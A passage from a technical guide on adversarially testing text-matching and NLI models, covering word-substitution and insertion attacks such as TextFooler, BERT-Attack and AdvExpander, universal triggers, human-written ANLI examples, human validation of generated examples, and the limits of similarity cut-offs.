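The sentence-similarity filter did little to limit the attack, which cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 4.0% with the filter and 3.6% without it. The average similarity between the original and edited hypotheses was only 0.45, compared with 0.86 for long film reviews, and Jin and colleagues note that the measure is less stable for texts of ten words or fewer. Many questions and search queries are that short, so a team testing a matcher on them can't count on such a filter to preserve the meaning.

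Some examples found against one model also work on others. ESIM mislabelled 45% of the SNLI examples that TextFooler found against BERT, and InferSent mislabelled 42%. A tester who pays for every query to a commercial matcher could therefore search on a free model first and submit only the edits that succeeded there.

### The genetic attack and BERT-Attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had earlier used a genetic algorithm, which works on many edited versions at once. The algorithm starts with 60 versions of the hypothesis, each with one word replaced. To replace a word, it picks one at random, finds up to eight close neighbours among the word vectors, keeps the four most likely in that position according to a language model, and chooses the one that most raises the probability of the targeted wrong label. It then combines pairs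 of versions, favouring the more successful ones, by taking the word at each position from one of the two. Each combination gets one more replacement, and the process runs for at most 20 rounds.

The algorithm's goal was harder than TextFooler's. It had to turn entailments into contradictions or the reverse, and it could change at most a quarter of the words, which is two words in a typical SNLI hypothesis. It succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs that a simple neural model had classified correctly. In one successful case, the premise describes a runner striving for the finish line, and the hypothesis is "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changed the model's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction".

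Jin and colleagues compare this 70% with 95.8% for TextFooler, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The programs have different goals and, as Yoo and colleagues point out, filter their edits differently.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model to propose the replacements. The program ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then gives the whole sentence to an ordinary BERT and takes BERT's most likely words for each position. The program leaves the original word visible during this step, because if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. One run of BERT supplies candidates for every position, and they tend to suit the surrounding words.

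However, BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Li and colleagues removed antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers, but they don't mention doing so for NLI. An antonym in a hypothesis can turn an entailment into a contradiction, so some of the program's successes on NLI may not be real errors by the model.

Li and colleagues ran all three programs against BERT models. The table shows accuracy after edits to the hypothesis.

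| Program | SNLI (%) | Queries per pair | MNLI (%) | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 14.7 | 613 | 21.8 | 692 |
| TextFooler | 4.0 | 60 | 9.6 | 78 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.4 | 16 | 7.9 | 19 |

Edits to the premise were less effective. BERT's accuracy on SNLI was still 16.1% under BERT-Attack and 20.8% under TextFooler, even though TextFooler changed a third of the premise's words.

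### What the success rate depends on

These programs differ in several ways at once, so the table above can't show which choice makes the difference. Yoo and colleagues separated the choices by running several search methods with the same permitted edits and constraints. They drew replacements from word vectors like TextFooler's, from WordNet, or from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. The table below gives the success rate against BERT on SNLI, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

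| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 18.5% (22) | 46.7% (30) | 84.8% (47) |
| Greedy | 19.8% (7) | 49.6% (19) | 87.3% (77) |
| Beam search | 20.1% (18) | 52.6% (49) | 89.4% (125) |
| Genetic | 20.0% (78) | 52.2% (250) | 89.0% (477) |

The greedy method tries every permitted replacement at every position, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best versions at each step.

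The search method changes the success rate by at most six points, while the source of replacements changes it by about 70. The strictness of the constraints probably matters just as much. Attacks using TextFooler's word ranking succeeded 95.5% of the time in Jin and colleagues' experiment and 18.5% of the time in Yoo and colleagues'. Both experiments used BERT, SNLI and similar word vectors, but Yoo and colleagues required a word similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.7 and used a different sentence filter. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the attack's settings, and two matchers can be compared only if those settings were the same.

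The two papers' results also seem to conflict on whether ranking the words helps. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 4.0% when Jin and colleagues replaced the most important words, but only to 59.2% when they replaced random ones. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment, a random order lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.2 to 2.2 points. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, so a random choice often missed the word that mattered. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole sentence, and in a short hypothesis it soon reaches every word. Ranking is therefore most useful for long texts or when the tester wants very few changes. For inputs of a sentence or two, Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search.

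### Editing both texts

All of these programs edit only one text, which suits film reviews better than pairs. Whether a synonym preserves a pair's label depends on the other text. "Racer" can replace "runner" when the premise mentions a finish line, but if the premise says only that a runner is crossing a park, "A racer is outdoors" no longer follows. To avoid changing the label, a program has to use only very close synonyms, so it tests the model on little besides vocabulary.

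Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, avoided this by changing both texts together. The questions "What is ultimate purpose of life?" and "What is the purpose of life, if not money?" are labelled a match in QQP. Their program replaced "purpose" with "measure" and "life" with "value" in both. The new questions differ in meaning from the originals but still match each other. BERT's prediction changed from "match" with 99.4% confidence to "no match" with 85.2%.

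For non-matching pairs, the program takes questions from two different pairs and puts the same words into both. In one example, it started with a question about recovering a Gmail account and another about the best school management software. After it put "credit" and "score" into both, BERT classified them as a match, although one was still about how to get something back and the other about which is best.

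The program follows simple rules to keep the label. In a matching pair, it replaces only words that both texts share. In a non-matching pair, the two replaced words must both be nouns, both verbs or both adjectives. An ordinary BERT then looks for a word $w$ that suits both texts, by multiplying its probabilities in the two positions:

$$P(w) = P(w \mid \text{rest of text 1}) \times P(w \mid \text{rest of text 2}).$$

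Beam search picks the positions and words that most lower the matcher's score for the correct label. The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after the edits on 1,000 pairs from QQP and 1,000 from MRPC, a Microsoft collection of sentence pairs from the news.

| Pairs | QQP, before (%) | QQP, after (%) | MRPC, before (%) | MRPC, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 89.0 | 33.4 | 94.0 | 45.6 |
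| Non-matching | 99.6 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 2.0 |

The non-matching pairs were very easy to begin with, because the two texts were unrelated. A few shared words made BERT accept 85% of them on QQP and 98% on MRPC. PAWS had already shown that BERT accepts non-matching pairs that consist of the same words. Here, the texts share only some of their words and have different sentence structures, so the weakness is not limited to word order. But the search chose the worst words it could find for each pair, so the figures don't estimate how often BERT would accept unrelated questions in use.

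*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds words instead of replacing them. It parses both texts to find phrases that can take a modifier, such as a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. In a matching pair, it expands only phrases that both texts contain and inserts the same modifier in both. In one QQP pair about vehicle accessories that most people don't know about, it added "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in each question. BERT's prediction changed from "match" to "no match".

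A neural generator produces the modifiers. It learned which modifiers go with which phrases from a large collection of sentences. The generator turns a numerical code into a modifier, and the program adjusts the code to find modifiers that lower the matcher's confidence in the correct label. The program queries the matcher at most 240 times per pair. If several versions succeed, it uses GPT-2, an older language model, to pick the most fluent one.

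In a non-matching pair, the program may expand only one text, which is less safe because the added words can change the label. For example, the premise "A man is reading" and the hypothesis "A man in a library is reading" are a neutral pair, but adding "in a library" to the premise would make the pair an entailment. The search could add exactly the missing detail, though this is unlikely.

BERT's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 27.2% on SNLI and from 91.3% to 44.2% on QQP. The extra length did not cause the drop, since BERT scored 89.9% on ordinary SNLI pairs at least as long as the average expanded pair. The lower scores include pairs the program left unchanged because it found no safe place for a modifier. Without those pairs, BERT scored 6.2% on SNLI and 37.1% on QQP.

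Shao and colleagues also attacked a simple SNLI model that had certified robustness to word substitution, meaning its training provides mathematical guarantees against replacements from a fixed list. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| SNLI model | Unedited | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | AdvExpander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 27.2 |
| Certified model | 79.4 | 8.9 | 17.6 | 21.4 |

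The certified model did better than BERT against the two programs that replace words, despite its lower accuracy on unedited pairs. It still failed on most pairs, presumably because these programs use words outside the list that the guarantee covers. It did worse than BERT against inserted modifiers. A team that buys or trains a matcher with such a guarantee should therefore test it with kinds of edits that the guarantee doesn't cover.

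On QQP, BERT scored 36.6% under BERT-Attack alone, 32.8% when either BERT-Attack or TextFooler could succeed, and 22.7% when either BERT-Attack or AdvExpander could. TextFooler, which replaces words as BERT-Attack does, found few new failures, while AdvExpander, which inserts modifiers, found many.

### One word for every pair

A search can also look for a single edit that works on a whole dataset. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for one word, which they call a trigger, that makes NLI models fail when added before the hypothesis. The search requires white-box access because it uses the model's gradients.

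It begins by putting "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch. Let $e$ be the vector of the current trigger word and $L$ the model's average loss for the wrong label that the program wants, which is low when the model favours that label. The program uses the gradient $\nabla_e L$ to estimate the effect of every other word in the vocabulary and picks the one whose vector $e'$ minimises

$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L.$$

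It then repeats this with new batches. Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of ESIM and Decomposable Attention. They also tested the triggers on a model not used in the search, a version of Decomposable Attention with different word vectors. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding the trigger.

| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | Model not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
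| Entailment | nobody | 89.5 → 0.03 | 90.9 → 0.5 |
| Entailment | championship | 89.5 → 0.8 | 90.9 → 0.8 |
| Neutral | sleeps | 84.6 → 4.6 | 83.0 → 22.3 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3 → 73.3 | 85.2 → 60.7 |

These inputs are hardly valid examples, since putting "nobody" in front of a complete sentence garbles it, but they are useful for what they reveal about the training data. The triggers are largely the cue words that Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues had found by counting, such as "nobody" for contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then used strong cue words as triggers without searching. On entailment pairs, "no" lowered the accuracy of Decomposable Attention to 2.3% and "tv" to 1.5%. A tester who has already counted the cue words can run this check without gradients, in a single pass over the test set.

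Contradictions were much harder to break, and Wallace and colleagues suspect lexical overlap is the reason. If the models recognise entailment mainly by the words the two texts share, no fixed word can imitate entailment, because each pair would need a different word. Shi and Huang's program chooses its words separately for each pair, so it can exploit overlap in a way a trigger can't.

### How many queries to allow

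A search that finds nothing may have stopped too early. As a rough model, suppose each edit has the same small chance $q$ of making the matcher fail. The chance of finding at least one failure in $n$ queries is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.01$, 50 queries succeed for about 39% of pairs. Suppose the team retrains the matcher and $q$ falls to 0.002. The success rate at 50 queries drops to about 10%, but at 2,000 queries it only drops from practically 100% to 98%. Retraining made failures rarer, but nearly every pair still has one, so the 50-query result alone overstates the improvement. Real searches need fewer queries because they learn from earlier ones, but the effect is the same.

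In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), retraining a retriever (a model that finds passages for a query) on manipulated texts seemed to reduce the attack success rate much more under a small search than under a large one. The small search kept 8 versions of a text and tried 8 variants of each at each step, for up to 128 steps, or at most 8,192 variants. The large one kept 16 versions and tried 16 variants of each, for up to 512 steps, or at most 131,072 variants.

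An attack program that makes few queries can make a model look more robust than it is. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, tested a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Its accuracy was 59.8% against a program that used about 18 queries per review, but only 19.5% against their own genetic search, which used about 133. Part of that gap comes from the genetic search's looser constraints, which let it change far more words and sometimes replace "the" with "per".

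To avoid a false impression, a tester can raise the query limit until the success rate stops climbing, and report the limit with the result. More queries eventually stop helping. In Yoo and colleagues' comparison on SNLI, the genetic search used several times as many queries as beam search without finding more failures.

### When a search is worth its cost

If a matcher runs on the team's own computers, querying it takes little effort compared with checking the results. At 60 queries per pair, TextFooler needs about 60,000 queries to process 1,000 pairs. Against BERT on SNLI, it would produce about 850 examples from those pairs. Checking them all would take about 28 hours, assuming five judgments per example and the 24 seconds per judgment that Zhang and colleagues measured for PAWS. A team that only needs to estimate how many examples are valid can check a random sample instead.

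Written tests suit questions the team can already put into words, such as whether the matcher notices a change of direction or dosage. Every model gets the same pairs, so their scores are comparable, and a failure points to a likely cause. A search produces different pairs for each model, and someone still has to work out what the failures have in common. It is most useful once the matcher passes the written tests and the team no longer knows where to look, because it can find changes few people would have thought to try, such as adding "whom I interviewed" to two questions about cars.

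Most of the programs described here also keep the same correct label after an edit, so they can't show whether a matcher ignores edits that change the label. Chen and colleagues' antonym search does look for such failures.

Searches have become more efficient since 2020. In *RL-ATTACK* (2026), a program based on reinforcement learning lowered a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on MNLI to 0.9% with 15 queries per pair, while BERT-Attack lowered it to 7.9% with 19. We found no results for such searches against the language models of 2025 and 2026 on NLI or paraphrase identification, so we don't know whether these models would fail as often as BERT. A team that uses one can run a small search, preferably on a model that returns label probabilities, because *RL-ATTACK* lists several programs that use only the model's answer, and they used 1,000 queries per pair on SNLI.

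## Using people to write and to check adversarial examples

A search program tries only the kinds of edits its designers built in, and it can't determine whether an edit has changed the correct answer. Human writers can invent pairs that no list of synonyms would produce, and human readers can judge which finished pairs show a real error.

### How writers attacked NLI models

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by paying crowd workers to fool a model. A worker saw a short passage, the premise, and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model classified the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

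If the model chose a different label, the writer explained why it might have gone wrong, and two other readers labelled the pair. When both agreed with the writer, the pair counted as a model error. When only one did, a third reader decided. When the readers agreed on a different label, they could overrule the writer, and such pairs went only into the training data. The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed error, so they gained nothing extra from a mislabelled pair.

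In one pair, the premise is that a Mexican journalist was assassinated, and the hypothesis is that another individual "laid waste to" him. The premise entails the hypothesis, but the model labeled the pair "neutral", and the writer suspected that the model had not learned the phrase. In another pair, the premise is a news report about a motorcyclist who collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary". The model again missed the entailment. A program that swaps words for close synonyms would be unlikely to produce either pair.

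Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each against a stronger model. In the table, "apparent errors" are hypotheses where the model's label differed from the writer's, and "confirmed errors" are apparent errors where at least two readers agreed with the writer.

| Round | Model attacked | Premises | Apparent errors (%) | Confirmed errors (%) | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
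| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 29.7 | 18.3 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | RoBERTa, also trained on FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 16.6 | 8.1 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speeches and others | 17.5 | 8.6 | 4.7 minutes |

The readers confirmed just under half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3, so without them the models' error rates would have looked about twice as high. The confirmed error rate rose slightly in round 3, probably because of the new kinds of premise, since it fell to 6.9% on the Wikipedia premises.

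A team would need about eight hours of writing to collect 100 confirmed errors at 4.7 minutes each, the average across all rounds, plus time for checking. The choice of premises also affects what the writers find. In round 1, 38% of the examined pairs depended on numbers, often dates and ages, which are common in Wikipedia articles. A team should therefore give its writers texts from the matcher's own domain and sort the results by type, as Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) did for all three of ANLI's development sets in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*.

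### Test sets that fit one model

A test set built from one model's errors can make that model look worse than a less accurate one. Suppose matcher A gets 10 of 100 pairs wrong and matcher B gets 20 wrong, with 2 errors in common. On a test set of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although B makes twice as many errors on the full 100 pairs.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) object in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a new model can top an adversarially built benchmark by making different errors from the model under attack, without making fewer. They also point out that such a benchmark can leave out skills that the attacked model has already mastered. A later model could then lose one of those skills without anyone noticing.

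ANLI's results show that the concern is justified. The RoBERTa models attacked in round 3 scored 20.4% on that round's test set, while a BERT model trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4%, which is no better than guessing. RoBERTa was more than four points ahead on ordinary MNLI pairs, so choosing between them by round 3 scores would have meant picking the model that does worse on MNLI.

Nie and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing the model between rounds. In rounds 2 and 3, they also trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so a writer couldn't keep exploiting a quirk in one copy. The copies still scored only about 20% on their own rounds, well below chance, so the writers had found weaknesses that the copies shared.

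This answers the objection only in part, because every copy was a RoBERTa model and the gap between RoBERTa and BERT remained. A more varied group of models would probably help, as Nie and colleagues suggest. But ANLI is also hard for models its writers didn't attack, since seven of the eight language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 did worse on it than on MNLI.

The objection hardly matters to a team testing one matcher, because the team needs pairs that its own matcher gets wrong, even if other matchers get them right. It matters when the team compares two matchers, because a fair comparison requires pairs written against neither or against both. Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition in which people attack each system and record how hard it is to find valid failures. The confirmed error rate could serve as the score, provided the writers are equally skilled and the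 premises equally difficult.

The same concern applies to training. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or without a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on varied datasets from other domains. Random assignment makes this good evidence for question answering, but the study doesn't cover text matching.

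### How many generated examples survive a check

Human checks matter even more when a program writes the examples. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked edits that TextFooler and the genetic attack had made to reviews. They asked people to rate whether each edit preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the edit had made the review negative.

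The wording of the question affects the result. Earlier researchers often asked people whether two texts were similar, but Morris and colleagues argue that people may say yes when the texts differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. That would be a serious flaw in matching, where small differences often decide the label.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's filters stricter. They raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, values chosen with the help of human ratings, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT, though people rated only the reviews.

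| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Success rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5 → 7.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1 → 14.8 |

The word filter had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on SNLI rose to 69.8%, compared with 31.2% without the sentence filter and 9.0% without the grammar checker.

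This again shows how much TextFooler's success rate depends on its filters, but 7.2% isn't an estimate of how often BERT fails on SNLI. A strict filter also removes good synonyms, which may hide real failures. It can still let bad edits through, since even a close synonym can change a pair's label. Nobody checked whether thresholds chosen on reviews suit pairs of texts.

Some invalid edits come from the lists of replacement words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examines four common methods and finds that a large fraction of their replacements are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Methods that use WordNet ignore a word's sense in the sentence, so they could replace the "match" that lights a fire with "contest". This may explain part of the high success rate that Yoo and colleagues measured with WordNet replacements.

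A search also tends to pick out bad edits, because when an edit changes the correct answer and the model responds correctly, the search counts this as a success. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports that, in a human check of 100 successful attacks on sentiment classifiers, readers gave the same sentiment after a synonym replacement for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences that the search had found to be vulnerable.

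### What AdvGLUE discarded

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) carried out a larger check to build a benchmark called AdvGLUE. They applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, including QQP and MNLI. Automatic filters then removed examples that didn't also fool two other models, as well as word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people labelled each remaining example, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

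The table gives the success rates of three of the attacks, in percent, before and after all this filtering. TextBugger introduces typing errors.

| Attack | MNLI, before | MNLI, after | QQP, before | QQP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 61.5 | 1.6 | 48.6 | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 65.0 | 2.6 | 43.7 | 0.8 |
| TextBugger | 69.4 | 8.9 | 57.9 | 5.9 |

In Wang and colleagues' study, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. The paper's summary that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators too therefore overstates what the annotators found.

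At the midpoint of each range, the automatic filters would cut 1,000 generated examples to 300. People would then reject 60% of those, about 105 for lack of agreement and 75 for a changed label, which leaves 120. The 700 examples that the filters removed weren't necessarily invalid, because an example that fools only one model is still a good test of that model.

The limit on changed words is also a poor fit for short texts, since changing one word in a six-word question already exceeds 15%. This may be one reason QQP lost about 96% of its examples, more than any other task. Examples with typing errors survived best, probably because readers can still recognise the intended word.

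### Why a disputed pair proves no error

Readers also disagree about pairs that nobody has edited. Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless labels and unclear instructions from legitimate disagreement, where people understand the task but interpret the text differently. For example, they ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would probably say no, but some officials have ruled that a burrito is a sandwich. They also cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who found that 20% of examples across several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous.

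ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each pair, which show how divided people are. If 60 readers choose "entailment" and 40 choose "neutral", the majority label is "entailment", but a model that answers "neutral" agrees with 40% of the readers. Marking that answer as an error would reflect the voting rule more than the model. An edit that turns a clear pair into a disputed one can't count as an adversarial example, because the new pair has no settled answer, but it may still reveal something useful about the matcher's confidence.

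Agreement among readers doesn't always settle which label is correct either. In one ANLI pair, the premise is that a man gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both readers chose "contradiction", because people usually understand "some" to mean "not all". The model predicted "entailment", which is logically correct, since anyone who gave all of it also gave some. Instructions on how to treat "some" would resolve this case.

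A confirmed label can also go out of date. One premise describes a 2004 remake of the 1978 film *Toolbox Murders*, and the hypothesis says that the film is both 41 and 15 years old. The writer and two readers accepted this as an entailment in 2019, but the ages are no longer correct. A team that reuses old test pairs should check for labels that depend on the date.

### A checking procedure

A team should have its readers label each edited pair without seeing the original pair, the intended label or the matcher's answer, since any of these could influence them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis showed the readers of their new NLI pairs only the premise and the hypothesis, and asked whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true, must be false or could be either. Readers could also mark a pair as ambiguous, ungrammatical or dependent on outside knowledge. For paraphrase identification,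 the instructions would also need to list the differences the team has decided to ignore.

Training the readers first helps. Wang and colleagues gave each worker 20 ordinary examples, showed the correct answer after each one and admitted only workers who got at least 85% right. The team can also mix unedited pairs in with the edited ones. If readers disagree about 15% of the unedited pairs, the edits aren't the cause of a similar rate of disagreement about the edited pairs.

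Next, the team has to decide how many readers must agree, and it should do so before seeing any labels. Let $p$ be the share of competent readers who would choose the intended label. If the readers judge independently, a pair passes ANLI's check with probability

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)p = p^2(3 - 2p),$$

where the first term covers two immediate agreements and the second covers a tie that the third reader breaks. Under AdvGLUE's rule, at least four of five readers must choose the intended label, so the probability is

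$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = p^4(5 - 4p).$$

The table shows how often pairs would pass these rules, and a rule that requires all five readers to agree.

| Rule | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI: two of up to three readers | 50% | 78% | 97% |
| AdvGLUE: four of five readers | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| All five readers | 3% | 17% | 59% |

ANLI's rule would accept half of the pairs on which people are evenly split. Requiring all five readers to agree would remove nearly all of those, but also 41% of the pairs that nine readers in ten consider clear. Requiring four of five is a reasonable compromise for most tests. For errors that could do serious harm, the team might ask an expert to review the pairs that narrowly fail instead of discarding them.

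The team should also measure agreement before it discards anything. A common measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often readers agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, $\kappa$ is 0.6. For AdvGLUE's QQP examples, it rose from 0.30 before filtering to 0.51 afterwards. But removing disputed pairs raises the figure automatically, so only the first number shows how clear the generated examples were.

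Finally, the team counts the discarded pairs and records the reason for each. Suppose it runs a search on 1,000 pairs that its matcher classifies correctly, and the search changes the matcher's answer on 300 of them. The reported success rate is 30%. Five readers label each of the 300 edited pairs, with this (invented) result:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| At least four readers choose the original label | 90 |
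| At least four readers choose a different label | 90 |
| Fewer than four readers agree | 120 |

Only the 90 pairs in the first row are valid examples, so the success rate falls to

$$\frac{300}{1000} \times \frac{90}{300} = 9\%.$$

In the second row, the edit changed the correct answer. If the task has only two labels, the matcher was right to change its answer too, and these pairs count in its favour. In NLI, however, it may have chosen a third label that is also wrong. The team can keep these pairs, with the readers' label, as examples of label-changing edits.

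The 9% may still be too low. A program like TextFooler stops at the first edit that changes the prediction, so if that edit is invalid, the program misses any valid one it would have found later. The team can reject the invalid edits and let the search continue on those 210 pairs.

Reading all 300 pairs takes about nine hours at 21 seconds per label, the median time for the volunteers in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment. Reading a random sample would take less time. If readers confirm 30 of 100 sampled pairs, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and the success rate is probably between 6% and 12%.

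### Language models as checkers

Using a language model to do the reading would be much cheaper. An early form of this idea uses a model trained on NLI. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, tested whether a rewritten text $B$ means the same as the original $A$ by averaging the entailment scores in both directions:

$$MI(A,B) = \frac{L(A \Rightarrow B) + L(B \Rightarrow A)}{2}.$$

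They chose this check because ordinary similarity scores can be high for texts with different meanings, such as "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop". They discarded texts whose entailment score, averaged over both directions, was below 0.5. But a text can pass this test when entailment holds in only one direction. "A brown dog is running" entails "A dog is running" but not the reverse, so the ideal scores are 1 and 0, which average exactly 0.5, and the text is kept. Requiring a high score in both directions would avoid this.

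The evidence on newer models is indirect. For Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new pairs, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote hypotheses to fit given labels. The volunteers' labels matched the intended ones for 85.6% of the generated pairs they labelled, so relying on the intended labels alone would have left about one pair in seven with a doubtful label. The volunteers agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, that score comes from only 32 pairs, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English.

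The language models in that experiment got at least 93% of the final pairs right, but the volunteers had already removed the doubtful pairs, which are the ones a checker mainly needs to identify. ANLI is a harder test, and even the best model there, Grok 4.7, gave a different label from the confirmed one on about 22% of the pairs it was tested on. Some of those labels are debatable, and stronger models may do better, but an error rate like that is too high for models to replace human readers.

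A model used as a checker may also share the matcher's weaknesses. If both treat flights in opposite directions as a match, the checker will mark the matcher's wrong answer as correct, and the results will omit a real failure. Using a checker from a different model family may help, but RoBERTa and BERT failed on many of the same ANLI pairs.

A language model can still reduce the reading if people check its decisions. In the invented case, suppose a model accepts 150 of the 300 edited pairs as valid and rejects the other 150. People read all the accepted pairs and confirm 75. They also read 50 of the rejected pairs and find 5 valid ones, which suggests about 15 among all 150. The estimate is again 90 valid examples, or 9%, but people have read 200 pairs instead of 300. The figure of 15 is rough, and if readers find many valid pairs among the rejected ones, they should read the rest.

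## Auditing similarity scores and their cut-offs

A matcher that applies a cut-off to similarity scores can go wrong in two ways. The cut-off may be too high or too low, which a team can fix by moving it. Or the embedding model may score some non-matching pairs higher than some matching ones, and then no cut-off can fully separate the two groups. Testers can't tell from accuracy at one cut-off which problem a system has, so they need to examine the scores themselves.

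### Why no cut-off separates overlapping scores

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used the embedding model MPNet to compare other sentences with "Global warming is real". "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78, and "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81. A system that should accept only the restatement has these options:

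| Cut-off | "There is no doubt…" (0.78) | "…is a hoax" (0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 or lower | accepts | accepts |
| Above 0.78, up to 0.81 | rejects | accepts |
| Above 0.81 | rejects | rejects |

No cut-off gives the right answer for both. In general, if a non-match has score $s^-$, a match has score $s^+$ and $s^- \geq s^+$, then for every cut-off $\tau$,

$$s^+ \geq \tau \;\Rightarrow\; s^- \geq \tau.$$

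*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. The argument applies even if the two pairs share no text, because the system uses the same cut-off for every pair.

Long sentences make the problem worse because changing one word has less effect on the vector. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence in which funding "may be available" for certain grants. Its similarity to a version with "may very well be available" is 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

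A very high cut-off would exclude many reversals, but it would also exclude most true matches. In *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025), a cache tested on questions from Quora and Reddit could answer only 24% of them at a cut-off of 0.98.

Ordinary validation can easily miss queries that reverse the meaning of a stored question. For *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024), researchers tried cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.9 and chose 0.8. At that cut-off, the cache answered up to 68.8% of queries, and over 97% of its matches were correct. If only one test query in 200 reverses a stored question, accepting every reversal lowers the share of correct matches by less than a percentage point. Tests aimed at incorrect matches give worse results. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that earlier work on a cache called vCache found heavy overlap between the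 scores of correct and incorrect matches.

### A test set that separates wording from meaning

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied why reversals score so high. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they often replace most of the words when they restate it. Frias measured lexical overlap as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two texts. Naturally written reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. A test set written this way can't show whether a low score for a restatement reflects its meaning or its wording.

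To separate the two, Frias used a language model to generate four versions of each original text, one for each combination of the same or opposite decision with high or low overlap. The four versions below are illustrations based on the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", though Frias did test the change from "withhold" to "administer".

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
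|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the study drug from every participant who mentions chest tightness | Anyone complaining of a tight chest must not be dosed |
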